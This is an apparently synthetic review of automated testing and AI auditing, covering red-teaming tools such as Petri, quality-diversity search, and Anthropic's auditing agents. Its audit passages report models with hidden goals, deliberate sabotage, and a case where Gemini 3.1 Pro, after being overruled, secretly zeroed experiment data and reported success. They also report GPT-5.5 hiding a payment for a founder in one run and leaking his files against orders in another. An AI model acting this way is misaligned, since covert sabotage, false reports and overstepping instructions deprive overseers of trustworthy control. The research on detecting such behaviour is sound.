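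The judge's idea of failure is a little looser than the 36 dimensions suggest. One dimension, "misaligned behavior", is a deliberate catch-all for anything that might be concerning. Anthropic noticed that judges sometimes flagged a transcript under this dimension even when the rubric explicitly told them not to, apparently because they were reacting to something else in it. The developers added "distractor" dimensions, such as "disappointing behavior", where judges could record such things instead. Anthropic calls the evidence that this helped anecdotal, but the judges' behavior suggests that a judge model has some idea of failure of its own, beyond what people wrote in the rubric.

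Scores can vary even when the rubric is fixed. When Anthropic had the same judge score each transcript twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. Judges also disagreed systematically with one another. For example, o4-mini consistently rated transcripts as less misaligned than the other judges did. Replacing the judge model can therefore change the failure test even if nobody edits the criteria.

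The table places the seven methods on the four grades of change from the previous section.

| Method | Changes its search rule? | Changes its descriptions? | Changes its failure test? | Changes the standard for judging failure tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | No, it stores more files | No | No: crashes, hangs and memory errors | No |
| Adaptive stress testing | Yes, if it trains a policy | No | No: an event that engineers define | No |
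| Rainbow Teaming | No, it fills a grid | No | No: a judge model | No |
| AutoRedTeamer | Yes, it writes new attacks | Partly, it subdivides the categories it is given | No: a judge model that answers yes or no | No |
| AgenticEval | Yes, it writes a new attack strategy each round | No, once it has broken the regulation into rules | Only by adding criteria for new questions | No |
| CART | No, new results feed the same selection procedure | No | No: a rubric and scoring weights in the settings | No |
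| Petri | No, though the auditor adapts within a conversation | No | No: 36 default dimensions | No |

Most of these programs have no standard for judging failure tests, so there is none for them to change. Engineers compare and choose the tests outside the program. The "no" entries in the table describe only a single run. Between runs, people often change everything the table lists. For example, Anthropic released Petri expecting users to refine its scoring dimensions or write new ones.

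### How instructions steer the search

People also influence an automated search through the wording of its instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in thirteen ways. Some contained little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and defined its subcategories. Only some included worked examples of attacks.

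They then ran an experiment with five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target one of three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm) at one of three levels of detail. The least detailed version named only the kind of harm, the middle one a subtype, and the most detailed added a specific case. This gave 45 sets of instructions. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five targets, for 22,500 attacks in all.

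One judge model scored every response with the same rubric, so the failure test stayed fixed while the instructions varied. More detailed instructions lowered the attacks' success rate for loss of autonomy and for physical harm, where it was 12.5% at the most detailed level. For psychological harm, the success rate was lowest at the middle level of detail and highest at the most detailed level, where it reached 22.7%.

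A more precise instruction can make the search less productive. On the largest target, GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only physical harm, and about 5% of the time when they were more specific. Feffer and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's safeguards, which respond more strongly to explicit mentions of severe harm.

Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm did worse than those that did not, at 15.1% compared with 18.7%. Both results are limited evidence because Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove the examples and definitions themselves. They compared five original sets of instructions that also differed in other ways. The main patterns did reappear when a proprietary frontier model served as the attacker and as an additional target.

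Changing the kind of harm specified in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by an estimated factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. Both estimates are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models. Even so, a report of few failures may reflect the kind of harm sought almost as much as the model under test.

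Feffer and colleagues conclude that the coverage of a red-teaming exercise is largely a design decision, and that an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody was asked to look for. The second conclusion doesn't really need an experiment, and their experiment measured how often attacks succeeded rather than which unexpected harms turned up. They advise publishing, or at least describing, the instructions along with the results, because it is hard to interpret a success rate without knowing what the instructions were.

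### Why designers fix the failure test

The most obvious reason to hold the definition of failure fixed is to keep scores comparable. Suppose a company tests last year's model and this year's, and the new one scores lower on deception. If the definition of deception changed between the tests, the company can't tell whether the model improved or the test became more lenient. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the Petri guide that covers such comparisons, warns that changing the rubric between runs invalidates the comparison. Anyone who needs to refine the rubric should rerun every side of the comparison with the new version.

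Trying a different rubric in Petri should require only re-scoring the stored transcripts, because the judge scores transcripts after they are finished and the auditor never receives the scores. In a closed-loop tester like CART, a different rubric would have led the program to choose different tests, so the old transcripts would not show what the new version would have found.

A fixed test is also easy to automate. Fuzzers get a crash signal from the computer with almost no extra work. Without an automated judge, somebody would have to read hundreds or thousands of Petri's transcripts, which often run to tens of thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) each. Judge models need checking too, and Anthropic recommends comparing their scores with human reviews of a sample of transcripts. Much of that checking carries over from one run to the next if the rubric stays the same, but it would have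 to be redone each time the rubric changed.

The owner of a testing program sometimes has no authority to change what counts as failure. A bank that tests its chatbot against a regulation can argue about what the rules mean, but it can't replace a rule with a more interesting one that a program has generated.

A search also needs a fixed scoring standard, because it uses past scores to choose new tests. Suppose CART has run ten tests in one category and their average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.2. Somebody then improves the rubric, and under the new version all ten would have scored 0.6. The next test in that category scores 0.6, but the program's average rises only to 0.24 because the ten old scores still count. The program would keep testing the category far too rarely until somebody had the judge rescore the ten stored responses.

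## Can a tester learn new ways to describe inputs and behaviour?

Hardly any of the testers in the previous section changed how they described inputs or behaviour during a run. AutoRedTeamer came closest, by subdividing categories that its user supplied. A fixed description can prevent a tester from finding failures even when its failure test is sound. In the shop, the tester could not find most invented refunds until the engineer added the age of the order as a variable.

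Some programs learn variables like this for themselves. Many come from robotics, game design and artificial life research, and they collect varied behaviour rather than failures. Their methods could still be useful in testing, because a tester that sorts its results into a grid needs axes, and an engineer may not know which ones matter.

### Learning a description by compression

The usual tool is an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The encoder reduces an image or recording to a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the original from that list. Training lowers the reconstruction error, the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. A short list can't hold every detail, so the network tends to keep the most common patterns in its training data. The list can then serve as a description, and two images with similar lists count as alike.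 Researchers call the space of possible lists a latent space.

DeLeNoX, the spaceship designer mentioned earlier, alternates between using a description like this and relearning it. Its ships are black silhouettes on a 49-by-49-pixel square. In the exploration phase, it evolves ships by novelty search, which rewards difference instead of progress towards a goal. Each ship's score is its average distance from the 20 most similar ships, measured on 64 numbers from the encoder. A ship must also be in one piece and take up at least half the height and width of the square. Once the program has 1,000 ships, it trains a new autoencoder on them, and its 64 numbers define distance in the next round.

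Liapis and colleagues ran six rounds of this and compared them with six rounds that kept the original autoencoder. That autoencoder had learned from very simple ships, mostly V-shaped, so its features mainly detected diagonal edges. In both versions, the small networks that draw the ships grew more complex from round to round. With relearning, the ships developed curves and later spikes, becoming much more complex than the ships in the other version, and the features began to respond to round and vertical areas.

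It is hard to say how much more diverse the relearning version was, because any measure of diversity also depends on a description of the ships. Features from the third and sixth rounds gave high diversity scores to most sets of ships, even the simple ones from the version without relearning. Liapis and colleagues suggest that the later features are more general. But because the score depends on the description, a program can raise its score by changing the description without making any new ships.

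AURORA applies the same idea to robots. It is a quality-diversity algorithm, which builds a collection of solutions that differ and score well on a fitness function. Normally an engineer chooses the behaviour descriptor, such as where the robot ends up after a few seconds. In *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, Grillotti and Cully (2021) gave AURORA raw sensor data instead.

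AURORA picks robot controllers from its collection, alters them at random and runs them in simulation. It then encodes the data recorded from each run, by default as ten numbers. It keeps a controller that behaves differently enough from the rest or improves on a similar one. AURORA retrains the encoder at growing intervals, after 10, 30, 60 and 100 rounds and so on. Each retraining changes what the ten numbers mean, so AURORA recomputes them for everything in the collection.

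Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on three simulated tasks, with 20 runs of each variant. A wheeled robot explored a maze, a six-legged robot walked across a floor, and a robot arm pushed an air-hockey puck. The sensor data were overhead pictures in the first two tasks and the path of the puck in the third. For comparison, they ran a version with a hand-written descriptor, the final position of the robot or puck. They divided the area into 1,600 squares and counted how many contained at least one final position. AURORA reached nearly as many squares as the hand-written version on all three tasks, although nobody had specified final position as the thing to measure.

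It also found variety that the hand-written descriptor did not capture. The walking robot finished at a wider range of tilts, and in some runs it learned to roll onto its back. The puck reached the same squares by more varied routes. In air hockey, however, the version with the hand-written descriptor found solutions with better fitness scores. The range of tilts also narrowed when the encoder's description was limited to two numbers.

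People still chose the sensors and wrote the fitness functions, which penalized energy use in two tasks and rewarded a circular path in the third.

### A tree of descriptions

DeLeNoX and AURORA use one description at a time, and a search that is varied according to that description may be monotonous according to another. Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) tested this in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*. They used Lenia, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that each repeatedly update their value according to their neighbours. Lenia extends Conway's Game of Life, whose cells are either on or off, to cells with continuous values. Some of its patterns hold together and move about like microscopic animals.

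Each run lasted 200 steps on a grid of 256 by 256 cells. The program chose the starting pattern and seven parameters of the update rule, and received only the final image. Each exploration consisted of 5,000 runs. For the first 1,000, the program used random settings. It then repeatedly picked a target combination of descriptor values, found the earlier run that came closest to it, changed that run's settings slightly at random and ran Lenia again. Etcheverry and colleagues repeated each exploration 10 times with different random seeds.

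They began with five fixed descriptions, each consisting of eight numbers. One described textures, one described outlines, and one used statistics such as how much of the grid was active. The other two came from autoencoders already trained on a large set of Lenia patterns. To measure diversity under a description, they divided the range of each number into 20 bins and counted the combinations of bins that contained at least one pattern. There are 25.6 billion combinations, and 5,000 runs can fill at most 5,000 of them, so the counts are useful only for comparing one search with another.

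Each search found patterns that were diverse by its own description but much less diverse by the others. Etcheverry and colleagues had meant the texture description to capture textures in general, but the search that used it produced only vertical stripes, with many different spacings. A grid that sorts chatbot attacks by risk category and style could have the same problem. Every square might be full even though nearly all the attacks consist of a single message.

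"Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems" proposes searching for "meta-diversity", meaning a varied set of descriptions and varied patterns under each one. Its system, HOLMES, does this by growing a tree of autoencoders.

The tree starts as one small autoencoder, which the program trains after every 100 runs. When the network's reconstruction error stops falling, HOLMES splits it. The program freezes the network, so that it stops learning, and adds two new networks as its children. It then uses K-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the patterns the frozen network has received into two groups, based on the network's descriptions of them. The boundary between the groups stays fixed for the rest of the search. Each new pattern enters at the top of the tree, and each boundary it meets sends it to one child or the other until it reaches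 a network with no children. Each child is also connected to its parent, so it can reuse the parent's features and use its own capacity for what is different about its group.

HOLMES splits a network only after it has at least 500 patterns and a minimum amount of training. It stops growing after 11 splits, which leaves 23 networks. Together they have about 2.09 million parameters, slightly fewer than the 2.26 million in the single large autoencoder that Etcheverry and colleagues used for comparison, so any advantage of the tree is not due to having more parameters.

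The single autoencoder kept training throughout the search, but in all ten explorations its features had settled by about the fifteenth of 50 training rounds. In one exploration, they stopped changing after only 200 patterns. The networks in the tree learned very different features from one another.

This affected what each search found. Researchers have studied two broad types of pattern in cellular automata: localized patterns, which include the animal-like ones, and Turing-like patterns, such as stripes and spirals that spread without limit. With the single autoencoder, the search found a wide variety of localized patterns but little variety among Turing-like ones. HOLMES found more variety than random search in both types.

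Etcheverry and colleagues then added a small amount of feedback. After each split, the search paused while a simulated user scored the networks at the ends of the branches, then favoured the branches with higher scores. One simulated user preferred localized patterns and another preferred Turing-like ones. The search paused 11 times for about six scores each, or roughly 66 scores in 5,000 runs. In both cases, HOLMES found more diverse patterns of the preferred type with feedback than without it. The ranking of the methods did not depend on the number of bins.

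A real user might do worse than the simulated one, which was a classifier that counted how many patterns of the preferred type each branch contained. A person would glance at a few images and might change their mind halfway through.

One person judged diversity in this experiment, choosing the more diverse of two image sets 50 times for each combination of description and pattern type. For localized patterns, the outline description matched the evaluator's choice 98% of the time, while one of the two learned descriptions matched it only 10% of the time. That learned description reached 75% for Turing-like patterns. One evaluator is very little evidence about people in general, but the result shows that an autoencoder's measure of difference can be nearly the reverse of a person's.

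When Etcheverry and colleagues extended the search by 10,000 runs, HOLMES produced life-like patterns that emit other patterns, which they believe nobody had found in two-dimensional Lenia before. HOLMES had no measure of how interesting a pattern was. The researchers recognized that these were interesting while browsing the results.

### Giving the description a purpose

Compression tends to keep whatever helps to rebuild the data, useful or not. Two later methods from robotics let people state what the description is for.

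Bossens and Tarapore (2021), in *Quality-Diversity Meta-Evolution*, evolve the descriptions themselves. Their program maintains a population of small neural networks, each of which turns a long list of features into a few descriptor values. Each network gets its own archive of solutions, with those values as the axes. After filling and improving the archives for a while, the program scores each one on a "meta-objective" written by the user, such as how well the robot controllers in an archive cope with changed surroundings. It uses the scores to generate the next set of networks. It also stores past solutions in a database so that it can sort them by a new description without running them again.

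On a mathematical test function and a simulated walking robot, the resulting archives performed better on average than AURORA's and adapted faster to changes in the environment that were new to the program. Bossens and Tarapore have, in effect, built the meta-level search that Wiggins described, in which the rules being revised are the descriptions. The user still supplies the standard for judging the descriptions and, in the basic version, the long list of features.

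*Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Grillotti and Cully, 2022) presents the other method, RUDA, which builds on AURORA. Every so often, RUDA uses its collection of behaviours to attempt a task, such as navigating to random targets, and records which behaviours were useful. It then stretches distances near those behaviours, so that it keeps more behaviours like them.

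Suppose the program keeps a new behaviour only if it is at least 1 unit from its nearest neighbour in the collection. It would normally reject a behaviour 0.5 units away. But if that behaviour's average distance from the useful behaviours is 0.25 units, its relevance is 1 divided by 0.25, which is 4. The program multiplies 0.5 by 4, treats the behaviour as 2 units away and keeps it. In tests on three tasks with a simulated six-legged robot, the program produced collections that were diverse and well suited to each task.

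A failure finder could use either method to learn descriptors that help it find failures. The shop's failure finder might then learn which kinds of customer provoke insults. It would have no reason to learn a descriptor for invented refunds, because its failure test doesn't count them as failures.

### Learned descriptions in software and AI testing

Software testers have long wanted programs to work out input descriptions automatically. Many programs accept only text in a strict format. A compiler, for instance, rejects almost any random string before the string reaches the interesting parts of its code. A fuzzer for such a program needs a grammar, or a generator that follows one, and writing either takes a lot of work. Csmith, which generates test programs for C compilers, has about 80,000 lines of code.

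Since the 2010s, tools such as AUTOGRAM, GLADE and Mimid have tried to infer the grammar. *ELFuzz* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) describes such tools as still far from practical for real software, because the program analysis behind many of them does not scale to large programs. GLADE's developers claimed to have solved that problem, but a replication study raised doubts about the performance they reported. Grammars also can't express some rules, such as C's rule that a variable must be defined before it is used.

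ELFuzz has a language model write the generator instead of relying on a grammar. It starts with a short Python program that produces random text. In each round, the language model alters the current best generators by joining the beginning of one to the end of another, cutting one off at a random point and writing a new ending, or deleting some lines and filling the gap. ELFuzz runs the new generators on the system under test and records which parts of the code each one reaches. It then keeps a set of generators that together cover as much of the code as possible.

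Comparing generators by which code they reach works better than comparing them by how much they reach. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny program that reads brackets and asterisks. One generator writes only left brackets and reaches 6 lines of the program, while another writes right brackets and asterisks and reaches 11. Comparing totals would discard the first generator, even though it reaches code that the second misses. When they removed parts of ELFuzz one at a time, they found that this way of comparing generators contributed the most.

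On seven benchmark programs, ELFuzz's generators covered more than five times as much code as the next-best method in the best case, and triggered up to 216.7% more artificial bugs. The typical advantage is smaller. In a 14-day run on the latest version of cvc5, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be true, ELFuzz found five previously unknown bugs, three of them exploitable.

The original generator could in principle produce any text, including every input that the evolved ones produce, but in practice it would almost never produce a long, valid formula. The new generators changed the input description a great deal, if we judge it by what a search can reach within its budget. ELFuzz stops rewriting the generators before the main hunt for bugs and passes their output to an ordinary fuzzer as starting inputs. Chen and colleagues leave continuing the evolution through the whole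 process to future work.

Testers of neural networks often use latent spaces because changing a photograph's coordinates in one can produce another plausible photograph, whereas changing single pixels mostly produces noise. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) creates test images by moving between points in a latent space. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also generates tests in a learned space, guided by selected points called anchors, and needs no access to the internals of the network being tested.

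*VLAMotor* (2026) takes its description from the system under test, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. It chooses tests by distances in the model's latent space. A candidate test far from the training data is more likely to expose a failure, because the model is less certain about it. Two candidates close to each other probably trigger the same defect, so running both wastes time. If engineers then retrain the model on the failures, its latent space will probably change, and so will the tester's description.

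Some evidence suggests that the choice of description affects how well a tester does. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) presents STARLA, which groups similar situations so that its search has fewer to consider. STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing with the same amount of simulation, and its developers call the grouping one of the keys to an effective search. But random testing also lacks the rest of STARLA's search method, so this comparison can't show how much the grouping contributed.

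A more direct design keeps the search methods the same and varies the description. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) does this for robots whose tool has to pivot about a fixed point, as in keyhole surgery. It tries random search, a systematic sweep and a genetic algorithm with three descriptions of the tool's position. The paper notes that a new description changes what the genetic algorithm's operations do. For example, a small mutation in one set of coordinates may be a large jump in another.

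AURORA keeps relearning its descriptions as it searches for behaviours. Testers that do the same while searching for failures seem to be rare, although a handful of examples isn't enough to establish that.

### How far is this transformation?

In Wiggins's terms, these programs change R, their descriptions, and produce the new rules themselves. This goes further than filling a grid that people have laid out. In the shop example, the engineer had to think of using the order's age, but AURORA learned to distinguish robots by their tilt without being told to.

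The learning objective and the data stay fixed, though. The final image of a Lenia run doesn't show movement, so HOLMES could not learn a descriptor for speed however large its tree became. Similarly, a tester could not learn a descriptor for payments in the shop example, because the payment records are missing.

| Method | What it rebuilds | What the rebuilding aims at | What counts as a good find |
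|---|---|---|---|
| DeLeNoX | The distance between ships | Accurate reconstruction of pictures | Being unlike other ships, within fixed constraints |
| AURORA | Behaviour descriptors | Accurate reconstruction of sensor data | Being unlike stored behaviours and scoring well on the designers' fitness function |
| HOLMES | A tree of behaviour descriptors | Accurate reconstruction of images | Reaching new descriptor values, in branches that a user may have scored |
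| Bossens and Tarapore's method | The map from features to descriptors | The user's meta-objective | Scoring well on the user's fitness function |
| RUDA | Descriptors and the distances between them | Reconstruction, then usefulness for a chosen task | Being unlike stored behaviours, with a preference for those near useful ones |
| ELFuzz | The program that generates inputs | Coverage of more code | New coverage, after which an ordinary fuzzer looks for bugs |

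None of the programs in the table changes what it counts as a failure. The first three search for difference, and the others have goals set by a user, a task or a measure of code coverage.

Apart from fixed constraints, DeLeNoX scores ships only on novelty, which depends on how the ships are described. A ship that scored as unusual before retraining may score as ordinary afterwards, so Liapis and colleagues say that the system has its own evolving criterion of what is interesting. A program can therefore revise its own standard of value without human help, at least when that standard is "unlike the others". A failure test can't work that way, because most unusual behaviour is harmless and some failures are common.

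A new description can be valuable even when the failure test is already right, because it may help a search reach a known kind of failure. ELFuzz found its bugs in cvc5 without changing what counted as a bug. AURORA's walking robots are another example. Suppose an engineer already counts an overturned robot as a failure. A search that sorts behaviours only by final position does little to favour overturned robots, because an upright robot can fill the same square. AURORA did collect some, and the engineer's existing test would have flagged them. In the shop example, the age of the order likewise helped the search reach invented refunds, once the failure test could detect them.

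Learning by compression tends to drop rare events, which is a weakness here. Suppose the shop's failure finder stores the payment records along with each conversation and trains an autoencoder on all 600. In 104 of them the agent says it has issued a refund, but in 4 of those it has not. If the encoder records only what the agent said and the decoder assumes a payment followed, the autoencoder gets the payment right in 596 of the 600 conversations. Using one of the encoder's few numbers for the exceptions would improve that by less than one percentage point, so the network will probably use the number for something more common, such as the topic or the customer's tone. After the engineer adds old orders, the exceptions rise to 40 in 600, so representing them would improve accuracy more.

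One possible remedy is to focus on the cases that an autoencoder rebuilds worst. Grillotti and Cully tried this to choose which of AURORA's controllers to alter next. In the maze and in air hockey, it did about as well as favouring novel behaviour. With the walking robot, the variety of final positions dropped significantly after 5,000 rounds. Grillotti and Cully suspect that the collection had filled with oddities that spoiled the autoencoder's training.

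## Can a tester find failures that nobody listed?

Petri has a catch-all dimension for anything that might be concerning, so its judge model can report a fault that nobody wrote down beforehand. A criterion this broad may be enough for a tester to surprise its engineers. But a tester can report an unlisted fault without acquiring a new idea of failure.

Suppose the shop's engineer replaces the judge model's two questions, about insults and private data, with a single question about whether the agent did anything that would worry the shop's owner. If the judge model can also read the payment records, it may well flag an invented refund, because it has learned from human writing that shops should not lie about money. The failure finder has then found an unlisted instance of a concept, "worrying", that it had from the start, and its failure test has not changed.

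A failure finder that acquired a new concept would end the run with a criterion it lacked at the start, such as "the agent claimed to have done something it had not done". It could apply this criterion to old conversations that had passed under the broad question, and to related cases, such as an agent that claims to have cancelled an order. If the original and current failure tests give the same verdicts on stored conversations, apart from the judge model's usual noise, the failure finder has only found new instances.

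The engineer supplied the question, but the judgement that an invented refund is worrying came from the judge model's training. It is worth asking where the judgement that something is a failure came from in any method said to find unexpected failures.

### Looking for anything concerning

In 2025, Anthropic introduced three auditing agents, language models with tools for investigating whether another model has hidden goals or other unwanted tendencies. One of them, the breadth-first red-teaming agent, holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, much as Petri does. Its instructions do not name the behaviour it should find.

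Anthropic measured how much the agent misses by testing it on models with known faults. Researchers wrote hidden instructions that gave a model one of ten quirks, such as excessive deference to the user, and the agent found seven of the ten. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of reading-group notes on the full report, the agent tried each of 255 seed instructions twice, a filter kept the 60 most concerning conversations, and the score was the share of those 60 that showed the quirk.

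According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the agent struggled with subtle quirks, such as self-promotion and deliberately poor research, and with quirks that are hard to provoke, such as writing code that merely passes the given test cases.

Seven out of ten is a good result for an agent with no description of its target, though the test may have been easier than a real audit. Boyer notes that the agent sometimes discovered a quirk from the target's hidden instructions, where the researchers had written it down. If a model had learned a bad behavior in training, its instructions would not describe it.

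The researchers chose the ten quirks because they already considered them concerning, so the test measures how well the agent finds unlisted instances of a broad concept. It can't show whether the agent could form a new concept, because a behaviour that nobody yet regards as a failure would not have been among the ten.

The agent also found a behaviour that nobody had implanted. In very long conversations, Claude 4 models sometimes expressed intense gratitude and then moved on to quasi-spiritual proclamations, a pattern that Anthropic named the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, used the same agent on four OpenAI models and saw similar behaviour, though less often. They judged it "more interesting than concerning". The agent found the surprising behaviour, but people decided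 not to call it a failure.

Other automated searches use a document to define failure. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user questions that lead a model to violate a written specification of its character. Their search may find a category that nobody had thought of, but the specification still determines what counts as a violation.

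### Fixing on the first idea

Anthropic's investigator agent can chat with the target, search the target's training data and use interpretability tools, which show what is going on inside the network. Anthropic tested the agent on an auditing game that it had earlier given to teams of human researchers. The target in this game is a model that has a hidden goal and has learned to keep it secret. Boyer says the target has 53 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, that share one root cause in its training data. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

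The agent solved the game in 13% of runs. Anthropic reports that it tended to fixate on early hypotheses, which is a serious weakness in a tester meant to notice the unexpected. Running many agents in parallel and having an outer agent combine their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

According to Boyer's notes, the outer agent started with ten reports picked at random. If each report had an independent 13% chance of containing the answer, at least one of the ten would contain it about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87^10). This estimate is rough because the ten reports may have come from runs under different conditions. But it suggests that pooling reports often gave the outer agent the right answer, which it then failed to recognize.

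Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent and to test it, so both percentages may be too high. According to Boyer, the investigator found harmful content in real models but missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail. Both agents date from mid-2025, so versions built on current models may do better.

The newer *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers more variety, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country. The models do not disclose these behaviours when an auditor asks directly. Here too, researchers chose the behaviours, so a better score would mean better detection of faults that somebody had already thought of.

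### Audits in which people did part of the work

The breadth-first agent's seven finds required a person to review the many potentially concerning transcripts it produced. For each model in their exercise, Bowman and colleagues had about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, or about 52,000 turns per model. They relied on summaries written by Claude as well as their own reading, and called this review the most labour-intensive part of the assessment.

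However, summaries can lose the evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it, and mixed them with two benign models. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

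The auditor identified all five models correctly, but the automated agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. He caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The agent had almost always scored individual transcripts correctly, but all five models misbehaved in minor ways, and averaging hid the few damning transcripts. For example, if 394 transcripts score 2 out of 10 and 6 score 10, the average is 2.12, which is close to the 2.0 of a harmless model.

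Sabotage of Anthropic was already one of the scoring dimensions, and the auditor knew that he was looking for saboteurs, so the judgement of failure relied on a concept that people had listed. The broad dimensions were still useful. Many of the incriminating transcripts scored high on "Unprompted Bizarre Behavior", which does not mention sabotage. A vague criterion can bring a case to a person's attention even when the average score on a specific one does not.

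Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) relied even more on people in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. The researchers thought of situations in which an AI agent might do harm, wrote them up as simulated deployments, ran them through Petri and read the transcripts themselves. In one scenario, the manager of an AI company's research agent has overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, let the run finish, and reported success.

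The researchers then measured how often this recurred. A GPT-5.5 judge sorted 20 runs per model into categories that separated covert sabotage from interference the agent admitted to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 but told the team each time. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates because they adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models.

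These categories come closer to a new failure concept than anything the auditing agents produced. They draw a distinction that "anything concerning" leaves out, and a judge model can apply them to any further run. But people drew that distinction, and to assess the harm they compared Gemini's behavior with the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, because Google had not published a comparable document for Gemini.

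A second scenario shows how much judgement this can take. A founder who is closing his company wants to hide from his investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him by removing the payment from a spreadsheet. In another, it leaked his files to a lawyer and warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues count both as failures, since the agent could simply have refused. A criterion such as "the agent helped to conceal the fraud" would have caught only the first.

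### Sorting changes in behaviour

A tester can also look for unlisted behaviours without writing any scenarios. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared a model before and after a stage of training and looked for groups of changes that shared a cause in the training data. They used OLMo 2, a language model whose developer publishes its training data and intermediate versions. In the stage they studied, the model learned from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked accepted and the other rejected.

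Their program runs a test prompt through the earlier and later versions of the model to get an answer from each. It then feeds both answers through the earlier version and averages the network's internal activity over each answer. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector, or long list of numbers, that represents how the behaviour changed on that prompt. The program does the same with each training pair, subtracting the average for the rejected response from the average for the accepted one. The resulting vector represents the direction in which that pair pushes the model.

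The program then builds a matrix with a row for every test prompt and a column for every training pair. Each cell contains the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A standard clustering method puts similar rows and similar columns next to each other. A block of high values means the model changed on those prompts in the way those training pairs encouraged.

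Xiao and Aranguri sampled 350 real user prompts and 350 training pairs and noticed four clusters. In one, the model had learned to put headings in bold. In another, it had started giving longer replies to greetings such as "Hello". The third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the earlier version of the model refused and the later one obeyed. The fourth consisted of training pairs that discouraged this obedience. The same clusters appeared in fresh random samples, and direct measurements confirmed the harmless ones. For example, bold markers rose from about 1.1 per response to 6.1.

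The third cluster led Xiao and Aranguri to a fault that ordinary safety tests had missed. The later version refused harmful requests made on their own but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. On 120 prompts of this kind, 7.6% of its responses were harmful. When they removed the 30,000 of 378,341 training pairs that their method ranked as most responsible and repeated the training, the rate fell to 2.9%. This is good evidence that the method had identified a cause.

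A fault and a change of style look alike in the matrix. Bold headings and help with harmful requests both appear as blocks of similar numbers, and Xiao and Aranguri picked out the harmful one by reading the examples. They acknowledge that people have to interpret the clusters, and leave automating that step to future work.

The program could not have taken the judgement from the training data either. GPT-4o had graded the responses in that data against a rubric, and in the offending pairs it gave the higher grade to the response that complied, so the model's new behaviour was an improvement by that standard.

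Xiao and Aranguri discovered a new trigger for a known failure. The cluster presumably stood out because researchers have tested for compliance with harmful requests for years. A cluster that showed an unnamed fault would be easier to miss.

### Rules taken from the program itself

An older method from software engineering gets its standard from the system under test. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues argued that the biggest obstacle to finding many bugs is not knowing which rules to check. Hundreds or thousands of programmers set the rules of a large system such as Linux, and they write down few of those rules. Engler and colleagues therefore inferred the rules from the code, treating each line as evidence of what its programmer believed.

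Some of a programmer's beliefs can be inferred from the code with certainty. Using a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address, only makes sense if the programmer believes it is not null, meaning it points somewhere. One Linux driver checked whether a pointer was null and, if it was, used the pointer to print an error message. The two lines contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong, and a checker can report the contradiction even if it can't tell which.

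Other beliefs are only probable. If a call to "lock" comes before a call to "unlock" once, the pairing could be a coincidence. If it happens in 999 cases out of 1,000, the pairing is probably a rule and the one exception is probably a bug. The checker provisionally treats every candidate as a rule, counts how often the code follows it, and ranks the violations by a score:

z = (e/n − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

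Here n is the number of times the rule applied, e is the number of times the code followed it, and 0.9 is the share that Engler and colleagues typically used as a baseline. The score rises with the share of cases that follow the rule. If that share is above the baseline, the score also rises with the number of cases. An engineer reads the violations from the top of the ranking and stops when too many are false alarms.

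Six checkers of this general design found hundreds of bugs in Linux and OpenBSD, and the systems' developers later fixed many of them. The checkers also derived ten to a hundred times more rules than the researchers had previously written by hand.

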